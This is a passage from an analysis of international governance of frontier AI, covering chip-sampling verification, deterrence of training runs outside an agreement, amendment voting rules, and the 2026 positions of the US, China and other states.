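If the company misused 10 percent of its chips, a sample of 50 would include at least one misused chip 99.5 percent of the time. At 1 percent misuse, that falls to about 40 percent, and inspectors would have to sample about 300 chips to reach 95 percent. The method therefore suits very large training runs. Inspectors can't use it to find chips that a company never declared, so Shavit also wanted to track chip sales.

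*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty with strict oversight above a computing threshold and a network of national AI safety institutes that can pause development if the risks are unacceptable. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express from autumn 2026, proposes limiting international verification to the most capable systems and covering the rest through national law, agreed capability thresholds, incident reports and a scientific panel.

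Trager and colleagues see problems with using the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which supporters of verification often cite, as a model for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency's inspections verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. In AI, the leading states, the United States and China, most need inspecting, and each could veto action by the Security Council. Both would also worry that inspectors might pass technical secrets to rivals. The IAEA eased a similar fear about intelligence reports by letting only a few staff see them and punishing leaks. Trager and colleagues thought such measures would help but that leading states would still withhold some information.

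**A coordinating committee** could publish common thresholds, collect incident reports and call meetings, but it would have no inspectors or penalties. It might not need a treaty, since states and private groups have created international organizations without one, including the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, and the International Organization for Standardization.

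In the experiments by Carlsson and colleagues, non-binding pledges worked well only when players knew exactly how much each had to contribute. A committee that agreed on a definite safety threshold might therefore achieve more than one that issued general principles. But no player in those games gained by overtaking the others. *The Digital Gorilla* warns of "governance theater", in which the number of committees grows but decisions stall.

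### A training run outside the agreement

Suppose a company in a country outside the certification scheme wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations on 20,000 chips. At the speed assumed above, the run would take about 145 days.

Members have the most control before it starts. If the country has no suitable chips, exporters can refuse to supply them. If the company tries to rent computing power in a certified state, the data centre there must refuse because the company has no licence. This requirement would close the kind of rental loophole that weakened American chip controls. Neither measure helps if the company already owns the chips or can get them from smugglers.

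Once the run has begun, no member can order it to stop. The world body has no right to inspect a non-member, although a register of chips might reveal where the run is taking place. Control then depends on what the host government expects to lose. If hosting the run is worth *b* to the government, sanctions would cost it *L*, and the chance that members notice and act is *q*, the threat works when:

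*q* × *L* > *b*

If a government would gain $5 billion by breaking a rule and lose $20 billion if sanctioned, the chance that members notice and impose sanctions would have to exceed 25 percent to deter it. If the government valued a technological lead at $30 billion, even guaranteed sanctions would not deter it.

After training, members' power depends on what the company does with the model.

| The company's choice | What members can do | Does control hold? |
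|---|---|---|
| Sell access in member countries | Ban the service and products that use it | Mostly, if regulators can identify them |
| Sell only in other non-member countries | Refuse chips for the next model | Only over later models |
| Publish the model's parameters | Ask websites to remove their copies | No, because others can keep and share copies |
| Keep the model for itself or its government | Refuse chips for the next model | Only over later models |

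Trade sanctions work better on small countries than on large ones. If the United States refused to join, members that enforced the rules would have to give up American models and risk their supply of American chips. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade of departures. Suppose four members account for 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent of the market. The second-largest will stay only if the scheme covers at least 70 percent of the market, and the two smallest only if it covers at least half. If the largest leaves, coverage falls to 60 percent, so the second-largest leaves too. Coverage then falls to 35 percent, and the remaining two leave.

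In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with a few major players, whose trade policies would give other countries a reason to join. Trade could persuade many smaller states, but the major players would need another reason to take part.

### Is the core a world procedure under another name?

A body whose rules on training runs bind every country is by definition a world-level decision procedure, even if it is called a certifier. A critic could fairly say that polycentric governance has then given up the most important decisions.

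Part of the reply is that such a body wouldn't have the powers of a government. Under certification, it would issue certificates, while national regulators, customs officers and courts would handle enforcement. Nobody would have the monopoly of legitimate force that Vincent Ostrom used to identify a monocentric system. Some hierarchy is also compatible with the theory. *Governing Complexity* (2017) notes that polycentric thinking doesn't require assuming that polycentricity is always better than hierarchy.

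The founders could also limit the body's scope by listing the few matters it may regulate. But a threshold set in computing operations is unstable, because the computing needed for a given capability has been falling quickly. Lowering the threshold to match would bring many ordinary companies under the body's supervision without giving it any new formal power, while leaving it unchanged would let dangerous models escape regulation. Whoever had to keep making this choice would have real power.

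The right to amend the rules is a second limit. Suppose an agreement has 20 members that vote independently. Each has a 90 percent chance of voting for a useful correction and a 50 percent chance of voting for an unwise extension of the body's powers.

| Votes needed | Chance that the correction passes | Chance that the unwise extension passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 12% | About 1 in a million |
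| At least 15 | 99% | 2% |
| At least 11 | Almost 100% | 41% |

A three-quarters rule does well here. Unanimity would block most corrections, and a simple majority would let through many bad extensions. States often vote in blocs, however, so the real results would be worse. A clause that ended the agreement unless members renewed it would further protect against permanent mistakes, but a few members could then threaten to let it lapse to win concessions.

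The third limit is the right to leave, which makes the reply fail for the worst risks. If a country can leave easily and then host a dangerous training run, the core rules don't bind everyone, and the least careful country can still endanger the rest. Sanctions harsh enough to deter leaving would bring the core rules closer to binding everyone, but they would give a dissatisfied country little real choice. Founders can soften this with a long notice period and a fair hearing, but they can't offer both free exit and complete protection.

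An effective core would therefore be a world procedure for training runs and open-weight releases, though a narrow one. Its narrowness still matters because people could keep different rules on everything else, and governments outside the body running it could challenge that body. These safeguards would be much weaker if one or two powerful states controlled the core.

### Would states accept a core?

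The most support in 2026 came from countries with few leading developers. Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa were among the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models on 21 September. The call stayed open for signature, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories the next day. India, like the United States and China, was not among the early signatories.

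The institution that the call asked UN members to explore could become any of the three designs, depending on the powers governments gave it. The two initiators looked to different forums. Enikos's *AI: 22 χώρες ζητούν να παραμείνει «υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο»* (2026) reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave the form open so that nobody would reject it merely for being part of the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the idea.

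Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed such calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September that the United States opposed any centralised international control of AI, repeating the position he had taken there a year earlier. This seems to rule out an inspectorate with authority over American laboratories. The administration would probably also refuse certification, which would leave licensing to Washington but let an outside body judge whether American regulators were good enough. Its objection applies least to a committee without binding power.

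China is more favourable to international institutions, but not necessarily to strict rules. According to The Indian Express, Beijing supports governance centred on the UN and presents AI as part of countries' right to develop. China regulates AI tightly at home, yet people across Asia, Africa and Latin America build on its open-weight models. A common rule on publishing dangerous models could therefore limit one of China's main sources of influence in AI. The newspaper warns that an agreement without China would become a Western club and encourage a rival set of standards.

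The US and Chinese governments have been more willing to deal with each other directly. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that senior officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that week, the two sides agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November.

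An incident channel could become a two-country version of the third rule, on telling affected states. It suits governments that distrust each other because neither has to reveal how it trains its models, though it is much weaker than a right to inspect laboratories. If the two countries later agreed on limits for training runs, they could cover most of today's frontier development and use their markets and chips to bring in other countries. Other countries would then be safer, but they would live under rules written by two governments.

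Larger groups can be slow to agree. The UN convened its first group of government experts on cyber security in 2004, and a later group agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts or attack critical infrastructure themselves, and they should report software vulnerabilities responsibly. The norm on the use of territory is close to what a rule against hosting dangerous training runs would require.

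The next group failed to agree in 2017 because of disputes over self-defence and the laws of war. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two parallel processes, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. In 2021 both reaffirmed the 11 norms, which are still voluntary. A permanent UN forum has since replaced the Russian-sponsored process.

The Indian Express draws two lessons from this history: the main rivals have to take part, and a process that needs a decade to reach consensus is too slow for AI. The first group of experts met 11 years before the norms appeared. At the same pace, AI talks that started in 2026 would produce their first voluntary norms in 2037. The newspaper also argues that unenforced norms have some value because they give governments a common language and a habit of consulting each other.
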